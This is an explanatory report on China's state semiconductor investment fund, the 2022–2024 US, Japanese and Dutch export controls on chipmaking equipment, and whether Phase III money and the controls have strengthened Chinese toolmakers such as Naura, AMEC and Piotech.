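# China's Big Fund and the localization of chipmaking equipment after the US export controls

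## The fund, the machines and the export controls

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is a state fund that buys stakes in Chinese semiconductor companies. The Chinese government created it in September 2014 to make China less dependent on foreign chips, and raised money for a second phase in 2019 and a third in 2024. Its largest early investments went into fabs, the factories that make chips on discs of silicon called wafers. The fabs' machines come mostly from abroad, and in 2022 and 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted the sale of the most advanced ones to China. According to press reports, the fund's third phase was turning toward toolmakers, which build the machines, and suppliers of materials.

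Some people think the export controls gave Chinese toolmakers a market they could not have won on their own. Others think that lithography, the step that uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and the chemicals it needs still limit what China can make, including AI chips. Both arguments depend on how the fund invests, what each machine does and what the controls forbid.

### The Big Fund

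Each phase of the fund is a separate company with its own shareholders, nearly all of them state entities. In the 2014 company, the Ministry of Finance held about 37%, the state-owned China Development Bank 22% and the national tobacco monopoly 11%. The ministry also holds the biggest stake in the third phase, alongside state banks and investment firms with ties to local governments, as Lim reported in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (2024). Six large state banks together contributed 114 billion yuan to the third phase, about a third of the total.

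The first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) in 2014, the second 204.1 billion ($28.7 billion) in 2019 and the third 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. In yuan, the third is slightly larger than the first two together. Shareholders have pledged these sums, but the fund has not necessarily spent them.

The fund's board sets the strategy and approves large projects. Sino IC Capital, a management company that China Development Bank set up in 2014, carries out the investments. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the head of the fund and the chief executive of Sino IC Capital. Investment stopped for some months, and in March 2024 prosecutors indicted the chief executive for bribery.

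The fund buys equity rather than giving grants. In a direct deal, it buys a minority stake in a listed chip company, or in a subsidiary that owns a single fab, and the company spends the new capital on buildings and machines. The fund also puts money into sub-funds, which have other shareholders and their own managers, who choose the companies. In January 2025, for example, the third phase and a Shanghai investment firm started a 60-billion-yuan fund for the AI industry. Sub-funds make the money harder to follow because the company that receives it lists the sub-fund, not the Big Fund, as a shareholder. The Big Fund also has no website, so outsiders piece together its investments from company registers, stock-exchange filings and the press.

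### One wafer through a fab

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers, which a fab builds one on top of another by sending the wafer repeatedly through the same loop of machines. Five companies sell an estimated 80 to 85% of these machines worldwide: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and ASML of the Netherlands. The estimate comes from the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigated all five.

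The loop starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of metal or insulator over the wafer. Applied Materials is the leading supplier, with Lam and Tokyo Electron as rivals. ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, specializes in atomic layer deposition, which builds up the film a fraction of an atomic layer at a time. The Chinese challengers are Piotech, of Shenyang, and Naura, of Beijing, which has the widest product range of any Chinese toolmaker.

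The next step is lithography. A coating machine, usually from Tokyo Electron, spreads a light-sensitive coating called photoresist over the film, and the lithography machine shines light onto it through a mask that carries the circuit pattern. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. Its Japanese competitors, Canon and Nikon, mainly sell machines for older chips. China's long-standing competitor is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002. A newer one, Yuliangsheng, has reportedly built a prototype that a Chinese fab is testing.

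Lithography machines differ in how fine a pattern they can print. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print the most advanced chips. Only ASML sells them, and it has never shipped one to China. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* recounts that the United States pressed the Dutch government to block a sale in 2019.

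After the exposure, a developer washes away part of the photoresist. An etch machine then removes the film, usually with a plasma, wherever the resist no longer covers it. Lam is the largest supplier of etch machines, ahead of Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), of Shanghai, is the best-known Chinese maker, and Naura builds them too.

Cleaning machines then remove leftover resist and particles. Japan's Screen and Tokyo Electron dominate this step, and their main Chinese competitor is ACM Research (Shanghai). Finally, inspection machines check for defects and whether each layer lines up with the one below. KLA leads in inspection by a wide margin, and Shenzhen-based Skyverse is trying to catch up. The wafer then goes back to deposition for its next layer.

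The industry calls each generation of this process a node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. A 7 nm chip needs lines closer together than an immersion DUV machine can print in one exposure. With multipatterning, a fab splits the pattern of a single layer among several exposures, or deposits a film along both sides of each printed line and then etches away the original line, leaving two in its place. Immersion DUV can reach 7 nm this way, but this requires many extra passes through the deposition and etch machines.

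### The American rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls through licences. It can require a licence because of what a product is, how the buyer will use it, or who the buyer is. If the bureau announces a "presumption of denial", an exporter should expect a refusal.

The first broad restriction on chipmaking machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It added entry 3B090 to the US control list, covering certain machines that make advanced chips, mostly deposition machines for metals such as cobalt, tungsten and copper. From 7 October, anyone sending one of these machines to China needed a licence.

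A separate provision applied to the fab and not the machine. It required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, down to an ordinary spare part, if the exporter knew that the item would go to a fab in China that makes advanced chips. The thresholds appear in plain words in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022):

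- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nm and below, with transistors that stand up from the wafer surface and do not lie flat in it;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating features) of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

License applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs beyond these thresholds faced a presumption of denial. The bureau said it would decide case by case on applications to supply foreign companies' plants in China.

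The rule also restricted "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies. From 12 October, they needed a licence to ship equipment to such fabs, help others ship it or service it, even if the equipment was foreign and outside US jurisdiction. Service is important because toolmakers usually keep staff inside the customer's fab to help run the machines. Another provision affected the suppliers of Chinese toolmakers by requiring licences for items that would help China develop or produce its own chipmaking machines.

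American toolmakers could still legally sell unlisted machines to Chinese fabs that made 28 nm logic or older memory. The bureau expected the new machine entry to add only about 50 licence applications a year, and the provision on fabs about 25.

### Japan and the Netherlands in 2023

American companies objected that foreign competitors, which faced no such rule, could take over their orders. The US government lobbied Japan and the Netherlands, and both countries adopted their own controls.

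Japan acted first, requiring export licences from 23 July 2023 for 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection. The controls affected Tokyo Electron most, but also Nikon and Screen.

The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), came out on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export specified machines from the European Union, and the government can withdraw a licence on grounds of foreign or security policy. The order does not single out China. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) calls it "country-neutral" and justifies it by the military uses of advanced chips.

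In practice the order covered ASML's newer immersion DUV machines and some of ASM International's deposition equipment. It did not cover some older DUV machines, as the Dutch trade magazine Computable noted at the time. One of these was the NXT:1980Di, an immersion model from 2015 that can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning.

### The American extensions of 2023 and 2024

The next American round, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It abolished entry 3B090, moved the machines into older entries of the control list and added many more. The additions included:

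- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon and silicon-germanium;
- etch machines that work with atomic precision, and wet-processing machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as plain silicon;
- further kinds of atomic layer deposition, and machines that deposit the hard carbon films that fabs use as etch masks.

The bureau judged that, with few exceptions, fabs use the added machines only for logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or for chips with the same upright transistors. It also narrowed some entries from the 2022 list to avoid covering equipment for older chips. One commenter had pointed out that fabs had used a listed method of depositing tungsten for more than two decades, on chips of 90 nm and larger. The bureau narrowed that entry, and in several others it changed machines "capable of" a process to machines "designed" for it.

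The bureau's lithography controls went further than the Dutch ones. A foreign machine ordinarily falls under US law only if American content exceeds a set share of its value. For one class of lithography machine bound for advanced fabs, the bureau cut that share to zero, so a single American part was enough. This extended US controls to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch order had left out. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for both models. According to the AI Futures Project, China can still buy the NXT:1980Di under these controls, but only for some of its fabs. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would block those purchases.

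On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its export controls on chipmaking machines built abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires an American licence to send listed advanced machines to China, wherever they are built, if they are based on US technology or contain a chip made with it. A companion provision covers a wider range of machines when the customer is one of a small group of Chinese fabs and research centres designated by the bureau. Because almost every fab in the world uses some American equipment, the bureau presumes under this provision that any machine containing a chip meets the US-technology condition. Companies had until 31 December to comply. The same rule restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in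 an AI chip.

The rule generally exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and leaves those two to apply their own controls. It therefore mostly affects factories in places such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including those that American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers own.

The House Select Committee counts more than three dozen types of machine covered by the American controls that apply to the whole of China. Equipment for older chips stayed legal to sell. Machines that work equally well for old and advanced chips, which the committee calls "node-agnostic", also stayed legal to sell, provided that the buyer is neither on a restricted list nor making advanced chips.

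### The Entity List

The Entity List names organizations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. The earlier targets were fabs. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the list since December 2020, and the memory maker YMTC since December 2022. A listing cuts a fab off from American machines, whereas for a toolmaker it restricts the American parts, software and materials that go into its own products. Chinese fabs can still buy from a listed Chinese toolmaker.

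The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMEE to the Entity List on 16 December 2022 through *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022). It added most of the other large Chinese toolmakers on 2 December 2024, when *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) listed 140 more organizations.

| Toolmaker | Main machines | Listed from | The bureau's reason |
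|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE | Lithography | 16 December 2022 | Acquiring US goods for China's military modernization |
| Naura Technology Group and subsidiaries | Etch, deposition, cleaning | 2 December 2024 | Aiding the production of chips for military use |
| Piotech and four subsidiaries | Deposition | 2 December 2024 | Same as Naura |
| ACM Research (Shanghai) | Cleaning | 2 December 2024 | Same as Naura |
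| Skyverse and subsidiaries | Inspection | 2 December 2024 | Same as Naura |
| SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng | Several types; lithography | 2 December 2024 | Risk of helping Huawei toward home-made advanced chips |

Every company in the table needs a licence for all goods under US jurisdiction and faces a presumption of denial. AMEC, the etch specialist, appears in neither notice.

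## Whether the fund's money moved toward equipment makers

The Big Fund has earmarked a far larger share of its third phase for toolmakers and materials suppliers than it gave them in its first, but its visible spending does not show the same shift. By late 2026, the two Phase III equipment deals with a known price totaled 1.25 billion yuan, while a single new fab had attracted more than three times as much.

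### The reported turn

Phase I put 60 to 70% of its capital into chip manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025). One percent of Phase I is about 1.4 billion yuan. Phase II's largest investment also went to a chipmaker, SMIC, which received $1.5 billion (10.7 billion yuan). Both phases also bought large stakes in memory makers. Phase I holds about 12% of YMTC and Phase II about 11%, and Phase II also owns nearly 9% of CXMT, China's main DRAM maker.

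Those holdings appear in TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which sets them against a new strategy. In this account, taken from the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, Phase III has stopped funding mature fabs and rests on three pillars:

- equipment and materials;
- advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, along with chip designs that other companies can license;
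- AI chips.

Investors who spoke to the Chinese business magazine Caixin similarly expected Phase III to fund "chokepoint" sectors such as materials and equipment and leave mature segments to the market, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*.

In mid-2025, Tom's Hardware's *China to pivot $50 billion chip fund to fighting U.S. squeeze* relayed a more specific Bloomberg report that fund executives wanted to concentrate on lithography and chip-design software. Tom's Hardware's explanation was that Chinese etch and deposition machines were already good enough to develop without special help. Possible recipients included SMEE, for lithography, and Empyrean, for design software. The executives also hoped to merge small companies into stronger ones. But the fund had so far collected only part of its planned capital, because central and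 local authorities had become more selective after earlier spending produced few breakthroughs. Officials expected the shortfall to be temporary.

### Toolmakers in the earlier phases

The fund was investing in equipment makers long before the controls. Phase I invested in Naura and identified Piotech as an equipment target as early as 2014. It also backed Empyrean, so the fund had already invested in one of the two companies named in 2025 as possible recipients. In May 2026 Phase I was still among the ten largest shareholders of Changchuan, which makes chip-testing machines, and of the materials makers Yake and Darbond, according to 金融界's *起底国家大基金持股* (2026), a financial site's list of the fund's holdings in listed companies.

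Phase II put more emphasis on the supply chain from its launch in 2019, three years before the October 2022 controls, so those controls cannot explain the change. Earlier American restrictions on China's chip industry, which TrendForce cites as the cause, may explain it. In the trade press at the time, SMM's *project planning for phase ii of the large fund* presented equipment and materials companies as potential targets, but wafer fabrication remained Phase II's priority. Phase III is therefore better judged by its deals than by descriptions of its strategy.

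### Where Phase III keeps its money

Phase III invests mainly through three large vehicles, and press accounts have muddled their sizes. Guotou Jixin, which invests in equipment and materials, began in December 2024 with 71 billion yuan, 99.9% of it from Phase III. The joint AI fund, set up in January 2025, has 60.06 billion yuan, according to company records cited in The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*.

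A third figure, 93 billion yuan, comes from a Nikkei report. Shilov's *China starts Big Fund III spending* describes it as an initial sum for makers of equipment and materials but does not name the vehicle. Since the other two vehicles have known capital of 71 billion and 60.06 billion yuan, the 93 billion almost certainly belongs to the remaining one, Huaxin Dingxin, which leads the packaging and chip-design pillar and has no known investments in toolmakers. If so, counting the 93 billion as equipment money more than doubles the amount Phase III has set aside for equipment.

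On these figures, the three vehicles hold about 224 billion yuan, roughly two-thirds of Phase III's planned 344 billion. Guotou Jixin alone accounts for about 21% of the phase, whereas Phase I gave equipment and materials about 2% combined. Guotou Jixin is still far from investing all its capital, but if it does so as intended, the shift will be large.

### The equipment deals

Phase III's first known investment in a company came in September 2025, sixteen months after the phase was set up. On 12 September Piotech announced that its subsidiary Piotech Jianke would raise up to 1.04 billion yuan, including up to 450 million from Guotou Jixin. Trivium China's *The Big Fund III to make first investment in toolmaker* (2025) also identified it as the phase's first investment. The deal valued the subsidiary at 2.5 billion yuan before the new money, so 450 million would buy about 12.7% of it if the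 company raised the full amount.

Piotech Jianke took in only 1.15 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37.5 million. Its machines perform hybrid bonding, which joins chips or whole wafers face to face through direct metal contacts, without solder. One use is to stack the layers in high-bandwidth memory, and the United States had restricted sales of that memory to China nine months before the investment. The investment therefore addresses a foreign restriction. But bonding comes after a wafer has been through the repeated steps of deposition, lithography and etch, and the investment doesn't help China replace the machines that the 2022 and 2023 controls covered. Phase I of the fund had also already invested in Piotech Jianke's parent.

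The sum is only 0.13% of Phase III's 344 billion yuan and 0.6% of Guotou Jixin's capital.

In June 2026 Guotou Jixin made a larger investment, paying 800 million yuan for 2.75 million new shares in AMEC, the etch specialist. It bought 53% of a 1.5-billion-yuan share sale, and a Shanghai state investor took another 40%. The sale accompanied AMEC's takeover of Hangzhou Zhonggui, which makes machines that polish wafers flat, as 钛媒体's *中微公司：配募获大基金三期支持，战略收购杭州众硅圆满收官* reported. The terms were ordinary. According to the underwriter's report on the sale, 中信证券's *发行过程和认购对象合规性的报告* (2026), investors bid for the shares, and all four buyers paid 290.88 yuan a share, about 2% below the recent market average, and may sell after six months. Because AMEC raised the money at close to the market price, it is hard to argue that the takeover depended on the fund.

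In July 2026 Guotou Jixin also became a shareholder of Shenyang Zhengxin, a holding company that the parts maker Fortune Precision (富创精密) had created to buy a supplier called Compart. Compart, based in Singapore, makes components that control the flow of gas inside chipmaking machines, and has more than 70% of the world market for one type of flow block. 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reports that Fortune Precision and its co-investors put in 2.17 billion yuan, borrowed another billion, and gained control of Compart in May 2025, more than a year before Guotou Jixin appeared in the company register. The fund's contribution is unknown. The register lists only 11.34 million yuan of capital for the holding company, a nominal figure unrelated to the purchase price.

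The table lists these stakes beside those of Phase I. For Phase II, TrendForce describes the broader interest in suppliers but names only chipmakers.

| Phase | Date | Company | Sum or stake | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 onward | Piotech | Early target | Deposition machines |
| I | 2014 onward | Naura | Shareholder | Etch, deposition and cleaning machines |
| I | Held in May 2026 | Changchuan | Top-ten shareholder | Chip-testing machines |
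| I | Held in May 2026 | Yake, Darbond | Top-ten shareholder in each | Materials |
| I | Held since before 2020 listing | National Silicon Industry Group (Shanghai Siltronic) | 22.86% at listing, 15.49% in early 2026 | Silicon wafers |
| III | September 2025 | Piotech Jianke | Up to 450 million yuan | Bonding and chip-stacking machines |
| III | June 2026 | AMEC | 800 million yuan | Etch machines |
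| III | July 2026 | Shenyang Zhengxin (Compart) | Undisclosed | Gas-flow parts for machines |

The two Phase III deals with a known price total 1.25 billion yuan, or 0.36% of the phase's capital and 1.8% of Guotou Jixin's. This is slightly less than the roughly 1.4 billion yuan that Phase I invested in equipment, although Phase I has finished investing and Phase III has only begun.

No Phase III stake in SMEE or any other lithography company is publicly known. The largest known equipment investment went to the leading Chinese maker of etch machines, in a field that Tom's Hardware had described as already good enough. There is more evidence of the executives' interest in mergers. AMEC's share sale accompanied a takeover, and Guotou Jixin bought into the holding company that owns Compart, though only after the purchase of Compart was complete. The 2025 report is evidence only of what managers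 intended. The plan to favour lithography may have changed, or the money may have gone through a sub-fund that nobody has connected to the Big Fund.

### Money that still goes to fabs

On 1 September 2026, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong announced a new fab in Wuxi with Phase III as an investor. This was less than a month after TrendForce relayed the claim that Phase III had moved away from mature fabs. Huaxin Dingxin was to pay $625.5 million in cash for 15% of the project, according to the company's filing as reported in 陈's *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期* (2026). That is about 4.2 billion yuan at the mid-2026 exchange rate, nine times the Piotech Jianke investment. By 8 October, the company register listed Huaxin Dingxin as a 15% shareholder, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元* (2026).

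The fab will process about 55,000 wafers a month. It will use "specialty" technology, Hua Hong's line of business, to make products such as power chips and memory built into controllers, which do not depend on the most advanced nodes. The fund had already invested in Hua Hong's companies. A stock-exchange filing by Hua Hong shows that Phase II owns 29% of another of its Wuxi manufacturing companies and that both earlier phases are shareholders in a third company.

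It is the clearest evidence that the fund has not given up building fabs. Toolmakers may still benefit, because a fab spends much of its capital on machines and may buy some of them from Chinese companies. But they would benefit as suppliers, as they could have from the fab investments of Phases I and II.

In June 2026 the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder through a share swap, without paying cash. SMIC issued 547 million shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, to five minority shareholders of its Beijing subsidiary SMNC, including the Big Fund, in return for their combined 49% of SMNC. The fund exchanged an older stake in one SMIC fab company for a stake in the parent, and SMIC gained full ownership of the subsidiary but no new capital. Cao (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post, took the fund's new shareholding as a sign that Beijing still relies on it to finance expansion.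 Because the deal was a swap, it is weaker evidence of continuity than it appears. It shows that the fund has kept a large position in fabs, but it does not show where Phase III's money is going.

Meanwhile, Phase I is mostly selling its investments, and Phase II is both buying and selling. China Policy lists stake reductions announced or completed in early 2026, mostly in chip designers such as Telink (from 6.93% to 5.97%) and Anlogic (by up to 2 percentage points from 5.73%). But Phase I also planned to sell up to 3 percentage points of its stake in National Silicon Industry Group, the wafer maker in the table. Chinese chipmakers need silicon wafers as much as they need machines, so one phase of the fund is selling in materials while another is supposed to be buying.

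### What stays out of sight

Deals involving listed companies are better documented, because a listed company such as AMEC must disclose who bought its shares and at what price. For a private company, the register usually shows the new shareholder and the size of its stake, but often not the price. Huaxin Dingxin is known to have paid 300 million yuan for 31.58% of the chip-design company Tiansui Xinyuan. It also owns 18% of Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, a packaging company, but TrendForce does not give the price of that stake.

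The AI arm's investments are no better disclosed. TrendForce names three: YunSilicon, which makes networking chips, and the AI-chip developers TsingMicro and Beijing Aijieko Xin. On 19 October 2026 an official of China's industry ministry said at a press conference that the arm had backed a number of high-quality projects. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) pointed out that he did not say which ones or how much they had received. About 120 billion yuan of Phase III's planned capital is not in any of the three vehicles.

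If Guotou Jixin had made a single undisclosed investment of 5 billion yuan in a lithography company, Phase III's spending on equipment would exceed its spending on fabs. The known deals therefore show only the minimum the fund has invested in equipment, and they cannot prove that it has neglected lithography.

The corruption cases that interrupted the fund's investing add a further difficulty, because they began in July 2022, three months before the first broad American controls. They brought down Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, the president of Sino IC Capital. China Policy described both as still awaiting trial in early 2026. Investors quoted by Caixin expected the crackdown to make Phase III more cautious. Phase III did take more than a year to announce its first company deal, but the capital shortfall of 2025 could explain the delay equally well. Shilov also reported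 that Sino IC Capital would manage Phase III, as it had the first two phases, so the management did not change completely.

This timing makes it hard to attribute any change in the fund's behaviour to the export controls. The fund had just lost its managers to a corruption inquiry, so it had reasons unrelated to the controls to choose fewer companies and to prefer those that could claim to serve a national need.

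### Other state money

The Big Fund is also not the only public investor in the field. Several smaller funds appeared or grew in 2026:

- In February a Shanghai city fund for integrated circuits raised its capital from about 0.5 billion to 6 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026).
- In June CXMT, an Alibaba affiliate, Shanghai state capital and others started a 3.91-billion-yuan fund, described by Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*.
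- In July the state-backed insurer China Life announced a 5-billion-yuan chip fund and said it would supply 4.999 billion itself, as Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*, reported.
- In December companies of the state investment group SDIC planned a 1-billion-yuan fund in Wuxi with local partners, according to 每日经济新闻's *国投电子：拟出资3.4亿元参与设立产业基金* (2026).

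The China Life announcement came in the same week as a series of commentaries in the Communist Party journal Qiushi calling for "patient capital", meaning money from investors who accept more risk and wait longer for a return. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds* (Feng, 2026) connects the announcement to the commentaries.

Together the four funds have about 16 billion yuan, less than 5% of Phase III, and none of them is reserved for equipment. China Life mentions chip designers first in its filings. These sums are still large for a toolmaker, compared with the 450 million yuan that Piotech's subsidiary was to receive. AMEC, China's best-known etch company, is itself an investor in the June fund, with a 7.7% share worth about 300 million yuan. It made that investment in the same month that it took 800 million yuan from the Big Fund.

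## The case that the controls created a market for Chinese tools

A chipmaking machine improves mostly by running in a working fab, and before the export controls few Chinese fabs would run a Chinese one. On this view, lack of customers held the toolmakers back more than lack of capital. The controls brought them customers by cutting Chinese fabs off from foreign machines, service and spare parts.

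Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that the controls had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American machines. They wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, with funding from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers whose industry loses sales under the controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thinks the controls almost certainly raised demand for Chinese machines. Industry insiders in China, quoted in Yicai's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026), credit the restrictions with faster growth.

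### From a lost supplier to a repeat order

Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) quotes a former Naura employee, who recalled that fabs such as SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". The fabs' caution made sense, since one bad machine can ruin wafers that have already been through dozens of steps. But it left Chinese toolmakers with few sales, and so little money for research. According to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023), Applied Materials spent more on research and development in 2021 than the five largest listed Chinese toolmakers earned in revenue.

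The former employee dated the change to the 2023 restrictions, when fabs "had no choice but to work with domestic suppliers". The argument then runs as a loop:

1. A fab can no longer buy a foreign machine, or the foreign company can no longer service the ones it has.
2. The fab tries a domestic machine on one step of its process.
3. Faults that did not appear in the toolmaker's laboratory appear on real wafers, such as stray particles or an etch that is deeper at the wafer's edge than at its centre.
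4. The toolmaker redesigns the machine using the fab's measurements.
5. The fab orders more, which pays for further research and gives other fabs a reason to try the machine.

The loop can start when a Chinese company makes spare parts for foreign machines. After the 2023 restrictions, Lam Research could no longer service some of its machines in China, and Naura developed replacements for their worn electrostatic chucks, the devices that hold a wafer in place. Hwatsing, which makes machines that polish wafers flat, is at a later stage. SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT all use its machines, and CSET notes that this is helping Hwatsing's research. China's share of world revenue from polishing machines, nearly all of it Hwatsing's, rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the first broad controls.

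### The 50% rule

The Chinese government has since added its own pressure. Three people told Reuters in late 2025 that chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a fab must show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published the rule, but officials enforce it through procurement tenders, which record who wins the bids to supply a fab's machines. They usually reject applications that fall short, and one source said they prefer a share well above 50% and eventually want 100%.

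Chinese authorities make exceptions to the domestic-equipment rule when domestic supply is short, and they relax it for advanced production lines because China does not yet make all the machines needed. The rule therefore applies most strictly to older chips. Foreign equipment for making these chips is still largely legal to buy under US controls, so the Chinese government is the one taking away the fab's choice.

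### Etch, deposition and cleaning

The evidence of technical progress is strongest in etch. By the end of 2025, Naura had etch machines in use at 14 nm and was testing others on SMIC's 7 nm line, according to Reuters' sources. It also supplied etch machines for memory chips with more than 300 layers. The tests may not lead to production orders, but both SMIC's 7 nm line and these memory chips are far beyond the thresholds in the American controls.

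AMEC's revenue grew 35% in the first half of 2026, to 6.7 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity*. The company attributed much of its rise in profit to etch machines for advanced logic and memory chips. Net profit quadrupled to 2.8 billion yuan, but about a third of that was a one-time gain from selling assets, so revenue is the better guide to demand.

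Elsewhere the gains are uneven. CSET compared companies' shares of worldwide revenue between 2019 and 2024:

- In dry etch, which uses plasma or gas, Chinese companies reached 11%, split about equally between Naura and AMEC. American companies still had 59%.
- In deposition as a whole, the Chinese share rose from 2% to 7%. Naura went from 1% to 10% in physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with metal. Piotech gained about four percentage points in chemical vapour deposition, which forms films from reacting gases, nearly all of it in the last two years. In atomic layer deposition, which advanced chips need most, China had less than 1%.
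- In machines that strip off photoresist, China tied with Japan at 35%. Most of this share belongs to Mattson, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016, so it owes little to the controls.

Within China, analysts cited by Reuters estimate that domestic companies meet about half of the demand for photoresist-removal and cleaning machines.

Tavenner (2026) found in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* that Chinese toolmakers gained further world share in deposition, etch and cleaning in 2025, but lost some in every major category of assembly, test and packaging equipment. The contrast fits the argument that the controls created a market for Chinese tools, because the controls concentrate on machines that process wafers. But China's share of the world market in testers for simple chips also rose 24 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 69%, without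 comparable controls.

### What the percentages count

*Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports the most quoted figure, a rise in the localization share from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, measured by number of machines. The Chinese research firm ijiwei gives the same 35%, but calculates that domestic toolmakers received only about 23% of the money Chinese companies spent on new equipment that year, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026).

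The 35% probably covers only machines installed during the year, not every machine in Chinese fabs. Even if half of all new machines were Chinese-made, the total number of machines in China would have had to grow by about two-thirds in one year to raise the overall share from 25% to 35%.

If both of ijiwei's figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese machine cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one. Chinese companies sell few of the most expensive types and also compete on price. The price gap also matters for the 50% rule, because Reuters does not specify whether the rule counts machines or money. At these prices, a fab that bought equal numbers of Chinese and foreign machines would spend about 36% of its equipment budget on the Chinese ones.

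| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 35% | Domestic share of machines installed in China | 2024 to 2025 |
| 23% | Domestic share of spending on new machines in China | Apparently 2025 |
| 9.6% or 15% | Two estimates of the domestic share of spending in China | 2023 |
| 11% | Chinese companies' share of world revenue from dry etch machines | 2024 |
| Up to 70% | Domestic share that YMTC plans for one new fab | Future |
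| Eighth to fifth | Naura's world rank by sales | 2022 to 2025 |

The spending estimates suggest that the domestic share rose to between 1.5 and 2.4 times its earlier level in two years, though different analysts compiled them. Comparing the 9.6% with the 35% would exaggerate the rise, because one is a share of spending and the other is a share of machines.

Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that YMTC aims to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth NAND factory from Chinese suppliers, well above the share in its existing operations. NAND is a favourable case for Chinese toolmakers because NAND makers add capacity by stacking layers, which relies heavily on etch and deposition. But advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment, as Li (2026) pointed out in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

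Naura's rank comes from the Japanese research firm Global Net. AMEC ranked 13th and SMEE 20th in 2025, whereas Naura was the only Chinese company in the top 20 in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). A sales ranking reflects the size of the Chinese market as well as the quality of the machines. Naura was already eighth in 2022, before the controls could have had much effect.

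### More toolmakers than the market needs

Gross margins at Naura and AMEC fell in 2025, though they should have risen if the controls had simply given Chinese companies a captive market. *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Naura's margin fell by 2.8 percentage points to 41.4% in the first nine months of the year, and AMEC's by 1.9 points to 39.2% over the full year. The pattern continued in the first half of 2026. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased revenue, by between 13.9% and 49.1%, but most did not improve their gross margins.

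The new market attracted too many companies. Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of China's trade association for electronic production equipment, told Yicai that dozens of domestic firms were making key equipment with no major differences between their products. When a fab divides its trials among many similar suppliers, each gets less experience, which weakens the loop.

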